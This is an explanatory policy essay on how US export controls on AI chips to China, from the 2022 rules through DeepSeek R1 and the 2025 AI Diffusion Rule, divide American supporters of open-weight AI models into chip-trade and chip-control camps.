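# How chip export controls divide supporters of open-weight AI

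## Open weights, AI chips and the two camps before 2025

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Training and running a model both require AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of calculation. The American company Nvidia dominates their design. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Many people in American politics and industry who want developers to be free to publish weights disagree about whether this requirement is wise.

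Openness supporters are the people and organisations that oppose legal limits on publishing weights, but they disagree about chip exports. Chip-trade supporters want few limits on selling AI chips abroad. They are mainly libertarians, chip sellers and accelerationists (people who want AI to develop and spread as fast as possible with little regulation). Chip-control supporters, mainly national-security hawks, also want American open models but want to keep AI chips out of China.

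The camps clashed in 2025 over the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the government withdrew within months, and then over Nvidia's sales of H20 and H200 chips to China. In 2023 and 2024, the more prominent argument was about whether the government should restrict the publication of weights at all, and people with little else in common took the same side.

### What publishing the weights allows

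A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long chain of calculations, and the weights are the numbers it calculates with. Developers train the model by running it on examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The examples for a large language model contain trillions of tokens, the small units into which developers divide text. After training, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send in questions over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

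In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, described the consequences of publishing a model's weights. Anyone who holds the weights can change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can adapt a model to another language or to a company's own documents with much less money and skill than training from scratch, but it can also remove the developer's safeguards. Publication is also irreversible. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, and nobody could recall it now. Finally, because holders can run the model on their own computers, a hospital can use it without showing patient records to an outside company, but the developer cannot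 see who is misusing it.

AI models can be open to different degrees. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model under a licence that forbids certain uses, while Mistral attached no such conditions to its open models. Few developers publish everything, and the training data often stays private. The dispute over chips concerns the weights, because rivals would otherwise have to use computing power to produce them.

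### Why a model needs chips twice

AI chips perform huge numbers of calculations at once, which suits them to both training and running models (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Only a few companies can make them. Compute, the total computing power available to a developer, limits what the developer can train. In early 2024, Mistral kept the weights of its larger model, Mistral Large, private. Its chief executive asked the public for patience, saying the company could do only so much with 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, cites this as an example of how rising costs hold open developers back. He expected a leading training run to cost more than $1 billion within a few years.

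Running a trained model, known as inference, also requires computation. Each answer has to be calculated anew, so the demand for chips grows with the number of users and the length of the answers, and the largest models are impractical on consumer hardware. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of the developer's training compute for free, but gets no compute to run the model. It is therefore coherent to favour both open weights and chip controls. The combination is still uncomfortable, because open weights give away the result of training, which chip controls were first meant to make expensive.

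### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It lists controlled goods, software and technology by their technical features and specifies the destinations for which a seller needs a licence. A company that wants to ship a listed chip to one of these destinations applies to BIS, where officials judge the application by a review standard. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal, and the applicant must give them a reason to approve the application. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts without presuming an answer.

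The choice of licensing standard can matter as much as the list. According to Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, the government told Nvidia by letter in April 2025 that the H20, which it had been selling freely to China, would need a licence with a presumption of denial. In January 2026 BIS moved the more powerful H200 to case-by-case review.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to list, BIS uses a measure named total processing performance, or TPP. It is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in the values the chip works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

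TPP ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The multiplication puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip that performs half as many operations as another, on values twice as long, gets the same score.

Reuters explained in a May 2024 report, carried by ThePrint, that existing law makes it much harder for the Commerce Department to regulate a model that people can freely download than to regulate a shipment. Unlike a chip, which has a maker, a buyer and a place where it is supposed to be, weights on a public website have no identifiable buyer, and copying them costs almost nothing.

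### The 2022 and 2023 limits

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the rule central to the later disputes. It covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain semiconductor manufacturing equipment. It also widened the controls on transactions that serve supercomputers and chip production. The equipment controls matter because a ban on imported chips does little in the long run if the buyer can soon make its own.

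*Back to the Future*, a note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, describes the Biden administration's approach as "freeze-in-place". Officials meant to cap China's access at a set level while American chips kept improving, so that the gap would widen. They gave little weight to the older principle of foreign availability, which holds that a government gains nothing by banning the sale of something the buyer can get elsewhere. The alternative is a sliding scale, under which the limit rises as China's own chips improve, so that American companies can always sell something slightly better. Much of the later dispute between supporters of chip trade and supporters of chip controls is over which of these approaches to take.

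Nvidia responded to the limit by designing chips that fell just inside it. The 2022 test combined calculating power with the speed of the links between chips, and the company's A800 kept the power of an existing product but had slower links. This was a handicap because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but Washington evidently considered it too small. On October 17, 2023, BIS announced a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 16. BIS dropped the link-speed test, which put the A800 under control, and kept the licence requirement for the whole of China, as the National Law Review noted. The agency also created a lighter procedure for some less sensitive chips. According to a summary on Mondaq, it covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were not meant for data centres. A seller to China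 notifies the government, which decides within 25 days whether the sale can proceed or needs a licence. The H100, a data-centre chip, has a TPP more than three times that threshold.

Nvidia then redesigned its chips again, introducing the H20 in late 2023. According to Rhodium Group, the H20 had much less raw computing power, which made it a poor choice for training large models, but its strong memory made it very good at running them. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch the weights from memory, and TPP does not measure memory. Officials had set their limits with training in mind, while the industry's demand was moving towards inference.

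Analysts disagree about what to conclude from this sequence. Triolo, who works for a consultancy and is a persistent critic of the controls, thinks that fixed technical limits cannot keep up with the industry, and he complains that the government never did a cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 rule. Rhodium Group judged it premature to call the controls a failure, partly because Washington had been slow to close loopholes. The redesigns alone cannot settle the disagreement. They show that a seller will build up to any published limit, as one would expect of a law-abiding company, but the limits still have an effect if the redesigned chips are worse for training.

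### The 2024 consultation on open weights

While BIS was tightening the chip rules, another part of the Commerce Department, NTIA, was considering whether to restrict model weights. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for a public consultation on models with widely available weights. NTIA opened it in February 2024 and received 332 comments. The commenters reached similar conclusions for quite different reasons, and only some of those reasons extend to chips.

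Libertarian and free-market groups objected to the government deciding the question at all, as the Reason Foundation did in *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024). In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, written for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI after the fact, whether the model was open or closed, and that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. They relied mainly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a federal court held that source code is protected expression even though it makes a machine do something, and reasoned that weights also communicate information to a computer. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties organisation, relied on a similar ruling, *Junger v. Daley*,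 in a May 2024 letter to Congress, but acknowledged a lively debate about which parts of a model count as speech. Extending these rulings from code to weights is doubtful, because people write code and can read it, while weights come out of training and nobody can read them in the same way. The free-speech argument also doesn't cover chips, which are merchandise, so a libertarian who opposes chip controls has to do so on grounds of free trade or government incompetence.

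Several commenters pointed to encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Strong encryption spread abroad anyway, and the Clinton administration took commercial products off the munitions list. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, concluded that restricting open models would slow American innovation without reducing the risk. This is a good argument about information, but it is much less clear how far it applies to hardware, because a few factories make the chips and nobody can copy one over the internet.

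Thierer (2024), in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, put more weight on foreign competition. Writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he gave the example of Falcon, a model from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it was the largest open model, with 70 billion parameters. Less than two months later, a version of Falcon appeared with 180 billion. Parameter count is a crude guide to quality, as Thierer partly concedes, but he argued that American rules bind only American developers and that the worst outcome for American security would be to lack such models at home.

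The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had publicly embraced accelerationism the previous autumn, was more suspicious of motives. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a digest of the comments, records a16z's warning about broad claims that open models are dangerous, especially from AI companies that want protection from competitors. Y Combinator, which funds early-stage start-ups, reported that a growing number of them were building on open models. Such investors have an obvious interest in open models, since a start-up that can download a capable one does not have to train its own or depend on a larger rival.

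Technology companies mostly stressed innovation and security. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted developers to be free to publish weights even for the most advanced models. IBM, Microsoft and the chip maker Intel also supported open development, and Intel thought openness would help people find faults faster. Meta (2024) made the most strategic case. It argued that if developers around the world build on American technology, American innovation and values spread with it, and that if the United States restricts its own open models, other countries will fill the gap. Meta nevertheless said it had held back some models, including one that reconstructs images from brain activity. In 2025, according to Rhodium Group, Nvidia and the Trump administration justified selling the H20 to China with almost the same argument as Meta's, that American technology should set the standard.

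Some commenters disagreed with all of this. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the wide release of weights for high-risk models. Withers, who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, argued that chip export controls limit what Chinese laboratories can train, but open weights "effectively circumvent these controls" by letting those laboratories download models they could not make. He added that a rival that relies on American models may neglect its own, so he suggested encouraging the spread of models near or slightly ahead of China's level while discouraging the release of the most advanced ones.

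NTIA published its conclusions on July 30, 2024. It examined marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and older technologies already pose, and found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government "should not restrict" the wide availability of weights for now, but should collect and evaluate evidence and keep the ability to act. This was a provisional win for supporters of openness, though the agency also accepted much of Withers's worry. It warned that open weights could undercut the aims of the chip controls by sparing "countries of concern" an investment in hardware, but added that nobody knew how large the effect was. It weighed this risk against the prospect that other countries would adopt American open models and have less reason to build their own or use someone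 else's.

### Who stood where at the end of 2024

The labels for the camps are approximate, and the consultation is a poor guide to them. NTIA asked about weights, not chip sales, so a comment in favour of open models does not show what its author thought about the H20. Some openness supporters have never taken a public position on chips and belong to neither camp. Nvidia is easier to place because it published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on its website and has long argued for looser limits on its sales to China.

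The hawks are harder to classify, since some of them wanted new powers to control AI models as well as chips. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Bill to Stop Adversaries from Gaining Access*, 2024). The bill would have given BIS authority to control exports of AI systems. McCaul told his committee, which approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, that it would allow controls on closed systems without affecting open-source models. The ACLU and Reuters both read it as covering open models too. In November, after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them tied to the military, had used a Llama model for military purposes, McCaul called the bill necessary to keep American AI out of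 China's hands. That record makes it hard to count him as a supporter of openness, though he plainly supports chip controls.

Two articles on Just Security, a national-security law site, made the clearest security case for open weights in 2024. One of them, *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, responds to the Llama news. It points out that the model dated from early 2023 and was already obsolete, and that China had models of its own that matched or beat American open ones. It argues that the real choice was whether the rest of the world would build on American models or Chinese ones. Supporters of chip controls later combined this argument with calls for tight limits on compute, but the article takes no position on chip sales.

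An earlier piece, Just Security's *Open Source AI*, fits the combination even less well. CNAS (2024) carried it on June 6, so the same think tank had now published both the case for open weights as a security asset and Withers's case for caution. *Open Source AI* urges Western governments to back open models against China's, but it also blames Western limits on China's access to technology, including semiconductors, for pushing Chinese companies into open source.

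## Early 2025: DeepSeek's open model and two arguments about chips

On January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. On hard tests of science, mathematics and programming, R1 matched or came close to OpenAI's o1, the leading model of its kind. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (Ball, 2025) pointed out that no other company had publicly managed this. DeepSeek also charged 27 times less than OpenAI for the use of its largest version. A week later, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). On January 27, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, about $590 billion, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

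R1 is a reasoning model: it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3, a language model it had released a month earlier, by giving V3 problems with checkable answers and adjusting its weights to favor correct answers. This training, called reinforcement learning, led the model to write longer chains of steps and catch some of its own mistakes. The extra training probably took little compute, but a reasoning model uses much more compute for each answer than a model that answers directly.

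DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.5 million, which excludes buying the chips, building the data centre and paying the staff. Reason's *How a Chinese AI Company Found a Way Around America's Export Controls* and the Independent Institute's *Is America Poised to Overreact to DeepSeek?* both wrongly give roughly that figure for R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. To cope with the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, according to Reason.

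Marc Andreessen called R1 "a profound gift to the world" and "AI's Sputnik moment" in posts quoted in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to economise. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group on internet policy, saw the "clearest, most unambiguous failure" of the attempt to hold back Chinese technology. On January 30 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also favours open models, drew the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* likewise called for creating an environment that encourages open-source AI and overhauling the controls.

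### The case for selling chips

The chip-trade argument starts from the principle that the state should not license general-purpose computing. In *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (March 2025), Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault observed that the law does not dictate how to build a computer but does forbid using one to hurt somebody, and they wanted the same approach to AI models. That approach extends naturally to chips, since the same chip can run a hospital's software or an army's. The Alliance for the Future, an accelerationist group, made a related argument in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), which credits the growth of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to their freedom to innovate without a licence.

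This principle relies on punishing misuse after the fact, which requires a court that can reach the culprit. An American court can fine an American company but can't punish the Chinese military. The principle is therefore a much stronger argument against licensing Americans than against licensing exports to a rival state. The Alliance for the Future seems to accept this distinction, because it wants export rules that target adversaries while keeping friendly nations supplied.

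Chip-trade supporters also argue that officials cannot plan a world market. In *Trump is (slowly) fixing Biden's mistakes on chips*, written in July 2025 for the free-market group Digital Liberty, Erwin blames "central planners" who thought the government could manage the global supply of advanced chips. The history of the H800 partly supports him. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, the Commerce Department realised within a month of the October 2022 rule that it had left a gap, but took until October 2023 to ban the H800. RAND concludes that the department should have acted faster, though a critic of planning would expect such delays from any agency.

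Supporters of chip controls offer more evidence that BIS is weak. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), the agency had two Mandarin speakers, two inspection officers for all of China and one for the rest of Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, noted that a single smuggled shipment was worth almost twice the agency's enforcement budget. These groups see the figures as a reason to fund BIS, and the extra $32 million it had requested is small compared with the trade it polices. More money would help with inspections, but it would do less to help officials know what to control. The 2023 limits, for example, did not account for the H20's strength at inference.

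The next premise is that buyers who can't get American chips will turn to Chinese suppliers. Erwin writes that other countries will "either buy our GPUs or China's", referring to the type of chip Nvidia sells. He also argues, as Nvidia has, that sales to China keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Ball supports chip controls but also thought that overly broad rules could make Chinese hardware more attractive to countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

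How far this is true depends on whether China has good chips to spare. In early 2025 Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it did not, because Huawei's Ascend chips were substantially weaker than Nvidia's and no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China. Erwin replied in July that Huawei had stockpiled nearly 3 million Ascend chips. But he also said that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made them. RAND describes TSMC's production for Huawei as a violation of American controls, and a January 2025 rule then addressed it. The stockpile is therefore poor evidence of what China itself can make for export year after year.

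Finally, the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Nvidia will have less to spend on research if it cannot sell to China. It compares AI to American steel, which fell behind foreign rivals after decades of tariffs and subsidies. The comparison is weak because tariffs protect companies from competition at home, which export controls don't do. The argument about lost revenue is stronger, and IFP concedes that broad bans can weaken American companies and push supply chains away from American technology. But Nvidia loses less revenue while chips are scarce, because it can sell them elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation expects that lifting the controls would raise chip prices for American companies and lower them for Chinese ones.

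The Internet Governance Project goes further and rejects the aim of the controls. It argues that businesses are competing, not countries, that users benefit, and that most Americans have no reason to care whether the best model comes from Silicon Valley or Beijing, especially if anyone can download and modify it. This is probably the most consistent way to favour both open weights and open trade in chips, because it treats Chinese and American open models alike as benefits. The position works if AI is mainly an ordinary commercial product. But the case for chip controls rests on the belief that AI decides military strength, which would give Americans good reason to care who can run it at scale.

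### Whether the free-speech defence covers hardware

In March 2025 comments, the technology policy group TechFreedom asked the government both to support open-source AI and to respect the First Amendment. The free-speech claim is doubtful for weights and weaker still for chips, which convey no message to their buyers.

A supporter could argue instead that chips are the means of producing speech, as paper and ink are for newspapers. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so the Constitution gives some protection to the materials of speech. But that tax singled out the press, while the chip rules sort products by performance and destination and apply whether the buyer plans to run a chatbot or forecast the weather. The buyer is also usually a foreign company abroad. A different law that stopped Americans from using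 chips to train or publish models at home would raise a more serious constitutional question.

### The case for withholding chips

Among supporters of open-weight AI, the Foundation for American Innovation made the fullest argument for chip controls. It argued that weights cost almost nothing to copy, so a limit on publishing them restricts only the developers who comply. It also said training costs were falling so fast that models as good as the best of 2024 would "diffuse by default", and that hundreds or thousands of new open ones would soon appear. The foundation concluded that any safety regime that relied on controlling the release of such models would probably fail. R1 was a good example, since an American licensing law would not have applied to DeepSeek.

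Chips are physical objects made by a few firms, so a government can count them. Amodei argued that a country might hide $1 billion of trade in chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips are hard to smuggle. The foundation wanted the government to study a way of checking chips' locations by measuring delay. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore were in Beijing, its reply would arrive too late.

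Counting chips doesn't show who controls them, though. IFP described how a smuggler could use an exemption for small orders, which let most foreign companies buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. Sixty shell companies could collect about 100,000 chips this way, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. A Chinese company can also get around the controls by renting chips in another country. But even controls that can be evaded may raise the cost of compute. Erwin, who thinks the smuggling problem is overstated, cites reports that an H100 costs up to $40,000 in China and $10,000 to $15,000 in the United States. If those reports are right, the controls have roughly tripled the price of each smuggled chip.

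The last step in the argument is that once everyone has the models, advantage lies in the compute to run them at scale and to train the next one. Ball says that most of the benefit of AI, economic or military, comes from serving a model to millions or billions of people. He sees the controls as an attempt to deny China a computing ecosystem, so one good Chinese model does not refute the case for them.

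In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B have the same open model. A has 1,000,000 chips and B has 100,000. Each country can use a chip to serve 100 users or to help train its own successor to the model.

| Illustrative case | Users served in A | Users served in B | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All chips serve users | 100 million | 10 million | 10 to 1 |
| Each country uses 50,000 chips to train a successor | 95 million | 5 million | 19 to 1 |
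| Efficiency doubles, and 25,000 chips now train the same successor | 195 million | 15 million | 13 to 1 |
| Efficiency doubles, and each country uses 50,000 chips to train a better successor | 190 million | 10 million | 19 to 1 |

Training takes the same number of chips in either country, so it uses a larger share of B's stock. If A trains the successor and publishes its weights, B can skip the training and go back to serving 10 million users instead of 5 million. A keeps its ten-to-one lead in running the model but loses the extra lead it had because B needed to train. The example illustrates with numbers the objection Withers raised in the 2024 consultation.

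Having ten times the chips also matters less for some purposes than for others. If B's army needs the model for only a million people, B has enough chips in every row of the table. The argument for chip controls is strongest where more compute keeps adding power, as in scientific research or training better models, and weakest where a modest amount is enough.

### Efficient models, Chinese chips and dangerous abilities

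Brookings bases its main objection to the controls on DeepSeek's efficiency. Engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, but scarcity forced engineers in China to find new, more efficient methods. When China eventually makes leading chips, it will have both the hardware and those methods. On this view, the controls have delayed China but will make it a stronger rival later.

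Amodei answers by explaining how training costs behave. He runs Anthropic, an AI company that keeps its models' weights private, so he sides with the chip-control camp only on chips, and he has a commercial interest in how people judge DeepSeek. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. A discovery that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. But he argues that better models are so valuable that developers still spend the $10 million, or more, to get a better model.

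He also thinks DeepSeek's saving was ordinary. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. Comparable American models were about a year old, so an equally good model should cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he estimates accounts for about another factor of two, so a cost as low as one-eighth would be unsurprising. These are rough figures from a competitor, and he did not disclose Anthropic's exact costs. He did say that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, far less than the billions in popular comparisons.

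The Foundation for American Innovation makes the same point with an analogy. If Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, oil reserves would have become more valuable. This result depends on people driving more, just as the last row of the table depends on both countries wanting a better successor. If demand for better models levelled off, efficiency would narrow the gap, as in the row above.

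DeepSeek could still have learned useful habits from scarcity, and the foundation grants that there is "some truth" in the idea. But it adds that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would do better without 90% of their computing power. DeepSeek's openness also weakens the Brookings argument, because American developers with far more chips could use the methods it published.

R1 is a weaker test of the controls than either side suggested in January, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the 2022 rule had failed to cover, a gap that officials had since closed. Without those H800s, the company would have needed H20s, whose computing performance RAND puts at 6.7 times worse than the H100's. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) found that DeepSeek used its hardware efficiently but still needed highly sophisticated chips. The Independent Institute,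 from the other side, admits that it is difficult to say whether the restrictions could have prevented R1. In testimony to Congress, Allen, an AI policy analyst, saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but he rejected the claim that high-performance AI does not need huge numbers of advanced chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in an interview that money was never the company's problem and that the chip embargo was. Both IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation cite him, and his statement is the best direct evidence that the controls were hurting DeepSeek, though it does not show that they hurt enough to justify their downsides. The argument for chip controls also risks being unfalsifiable, because supporters can treat a strong Chinese model as evidence of a loophole and a weak one as evidence that the controls work. The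 argument can be tested only if it is about China's total compute, which researchers tried to measure in 2026.

American open models that run on Chinese chips are a problem for both supporters of chip controls and supporters of chip trade. With enough software work, the same weights can run on either Nvidia or Huawei processors. Erwin says that Huawei's Ascend chips already power world-class models. If so, every American open model makes Huawei's chips more useful, and the United States can't prevent this by blocking a shipment. Supporters of chip controls have to rely on China making too few chips to use the models widely. Supporters of chip trade can more easily argue that Chinese buyers have an alternative, but they have less reason to hope that foreigners who adopt one kind of American technology will come to depend on the rest. IFP notes that most users can easily switch between models.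 A country that adopts an American open model could therefore run it on Chinese hardware or later replace it with a Chinese model.

American companies could run R1 on American chips, and if the United States has more compute, it can make more use of any open model, whoever publishes it. By the reasoning of chip-control supporters themselves, Andreessen was right to call R1 a gift. Their worry about Chinese open models is more about security, especially hidden backdoors that nobody can reliably detect.

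Some hawks who support open weights make an exception for models with dangerous capabilities. IFP wants to keep models secure from adversaries if their abilities favour attackers in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. CNAS (2025) recommended that the government keep assessing open-weight models and be able to protect highly sensitive capabilities if they appear. Ball judged that neither o1 nor R1 could carry out truly dangerous tasks, such as large autonomous cyberattacks, and that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks until models can.

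The exception for dangerous models fits badly with the premise that limits on weights bind only those who obey them. If an American developer withholds a dangerous model, a Chinese developer can later publish an equally capable one. The best defence of the exception is that when the first developer to reach a dangerous ability keeps it private, others have some months to patch software or prepare treatments. But the exception covers more models as ordinary models improve, so a hawk who applied it strictly could end up opposing the release of most leading models. The Foundation for American Innovation was more consistent in January, when it expected dangerous abilities to spread and wanted the government to concentrate on defence. By March it also wanted developers to tell the government about models that significantly advance dangerous capabilities, though they would still be free to publish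 them.

### What the groups told the White House in March 2025

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI action plan should contain. Just Security named export controls among the main themes of the submissions, but the phrase covered controls on both chips and open models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports Meta's warning that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the AI race.

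IFP's submission is the clearest example of a single document supporting both open weights and chip controls. To help American open models, IFP proposed prize competitions and free hosting on a public research computing service. It noted that users had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times in the previous month and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. It also wanted BIS to control the H20, which it said was about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Because TPP ignores memory, IFP proposed a separate limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. The limit would be 2 terabytes a second for data-centre chips with built-in high-bandwidth memory. That would have covered the H20, which reaches 4.0, but still let Nvidia sell something slightly better than the best Chinese chip, which reached 1.6.

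IFP also tried to reduce the cost to American companies by proposing "conditional" controls. A smuggling scandal would still lead to tighter rules, but chips with features that make smuggling harder, such as location checks, would be exempt. This would give Nvidia a reason to build those features. The proposal partly answers the objection to restricting the chip trade, although officials would still decide who may buy which chips.

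The Foundation for American Innovation similarly combined the two policies. Its "Open Source Diplomacy" plan called for the government's AI Safety Institute to check American open models for backdoors and vouch for them abroad. The foundation also wanted controls on the H20 and its planned successor, the B20, and limits on remote access. It conceded that existing controls had "failed to curtail" China's access to the most advanced AI abilities, but insisted they had limited the growth of Chinese data centres. It agreed on the first point with the libertarians who had declared the policy a failure in January, though it disagreed with them about the remedy.

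The R Street Institute came closest to the chip-trade position, under the heading "Avoid overreach on export controls". It asked the administration to revise and limit President Biden's final round of rules and to put competition ahead of controls, but it accepted that "some hardware-side controls will still play a role". It quoted Ball's remark that policy can reduce China's computing power but cannot weaken the minds of its best researchers, to show the limits of such controls. Ball had gone on to argue that the controls were still relevant.

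The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits, asked the government not to adopt export controls on open models. It warned that overly restrictive policies on "AI-related exports" would hurt American companies without stopping adversaries, but its submission does not mention chips. Neither does the summary that Ramaswamy and colleagues published for a16z. Mittelsteadt (2025), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued for open trade in *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*. He criticised American tariffs on imported steel, transformers and semiconductors but did not discuss the chip controls. *Comment on the Request for Information*, from the Consumer Choice Center, another pro-market group, endorsed a careful approach to chip exports to undemocratic regimes and looser rules for allies.

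None of these groups asked the White House to let Nvidia sell its best chips freely to China, a position that was easier to find in essays and blog posts. Caution may explain some of the difference, since coalitions have to satisfy their members and lobbyists ask for what an administration might grant. Still, in March 2025 much of the pro-market side was either asking for narrower chip controls or not addressing them, and one cannot infer a group's view on chips from its support for open models.

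### The House committee's findings on DeepSeek's chips

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were by then restricted. The committee relied on an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, of at least 60,000 chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100.

These chips had different legal histories. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought A100s in bulk before the 2022 controls, according to the Independent Institute. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and could still sell the H20 there when R1 appeared. Only the H100s, a sixth of the estimated total, had always needed a licence for sale to China. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the export rules. Amodei, working from an earlier version of the estimate,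 took the mix as a sign that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would probably have owned only H100s. But half of the estimated chips were H20s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limit.

On smuggling, the committee cited Singapore, where authorities had charged three people in a case linked to Nvidia chips for DeepSeek. It also found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. Ball had also thought distillation likely, because V3's outputs often named OpenAI as its maker. If they were right, DeepSeek owed some of its efficiency to compute that an American company had paid for. Distillation also works on closed models, so keeping the weights private would not have prevented it.

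The committee recommended controls on the H20, which the government imposed that same month. It also called for more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, location checks on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling, and a ban on federal agencies buying Chinese models. Finally, it proposed that restrictions on remote access cover models trained on American chips, and that BIS define AI models of national-security significance by what they can do. A supporter of open-weight AI could accept all the earlier measures and still object to these last two, because they would give the agency that licenses chips a role in controlling models.

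## January to May 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, its opponents and its withdrawal

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before it left office. Earlier chip controls had covered China and a limited number of other countries. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers that officials considered safe. It was also the first American rule to put the weights of some AI models under export control. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule.

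BIS left the restrictions on sales to China unchanged. The new limits applied to countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, so someone who wanted to keep AI chips out of China could still think the rule was a mistake.

### Three groups of countries

BIS put the United States and 18 other places in a trusted group: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of them could generally buy chips there without a licence after signing a certificate that promised, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the group. China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places, nearly all under American arms embargoes, still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country fell into a middle group. In a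 paper for CSIS, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) compared the three groups to first class, coach and no ticket.

The trusted group included only 13 of NATO's 32 members and 10 of the European Union's 27, leaving out Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, among others. BIS said that a government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and that its firms had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its partners. It did not explain why Spain qualified and Portugal did not.

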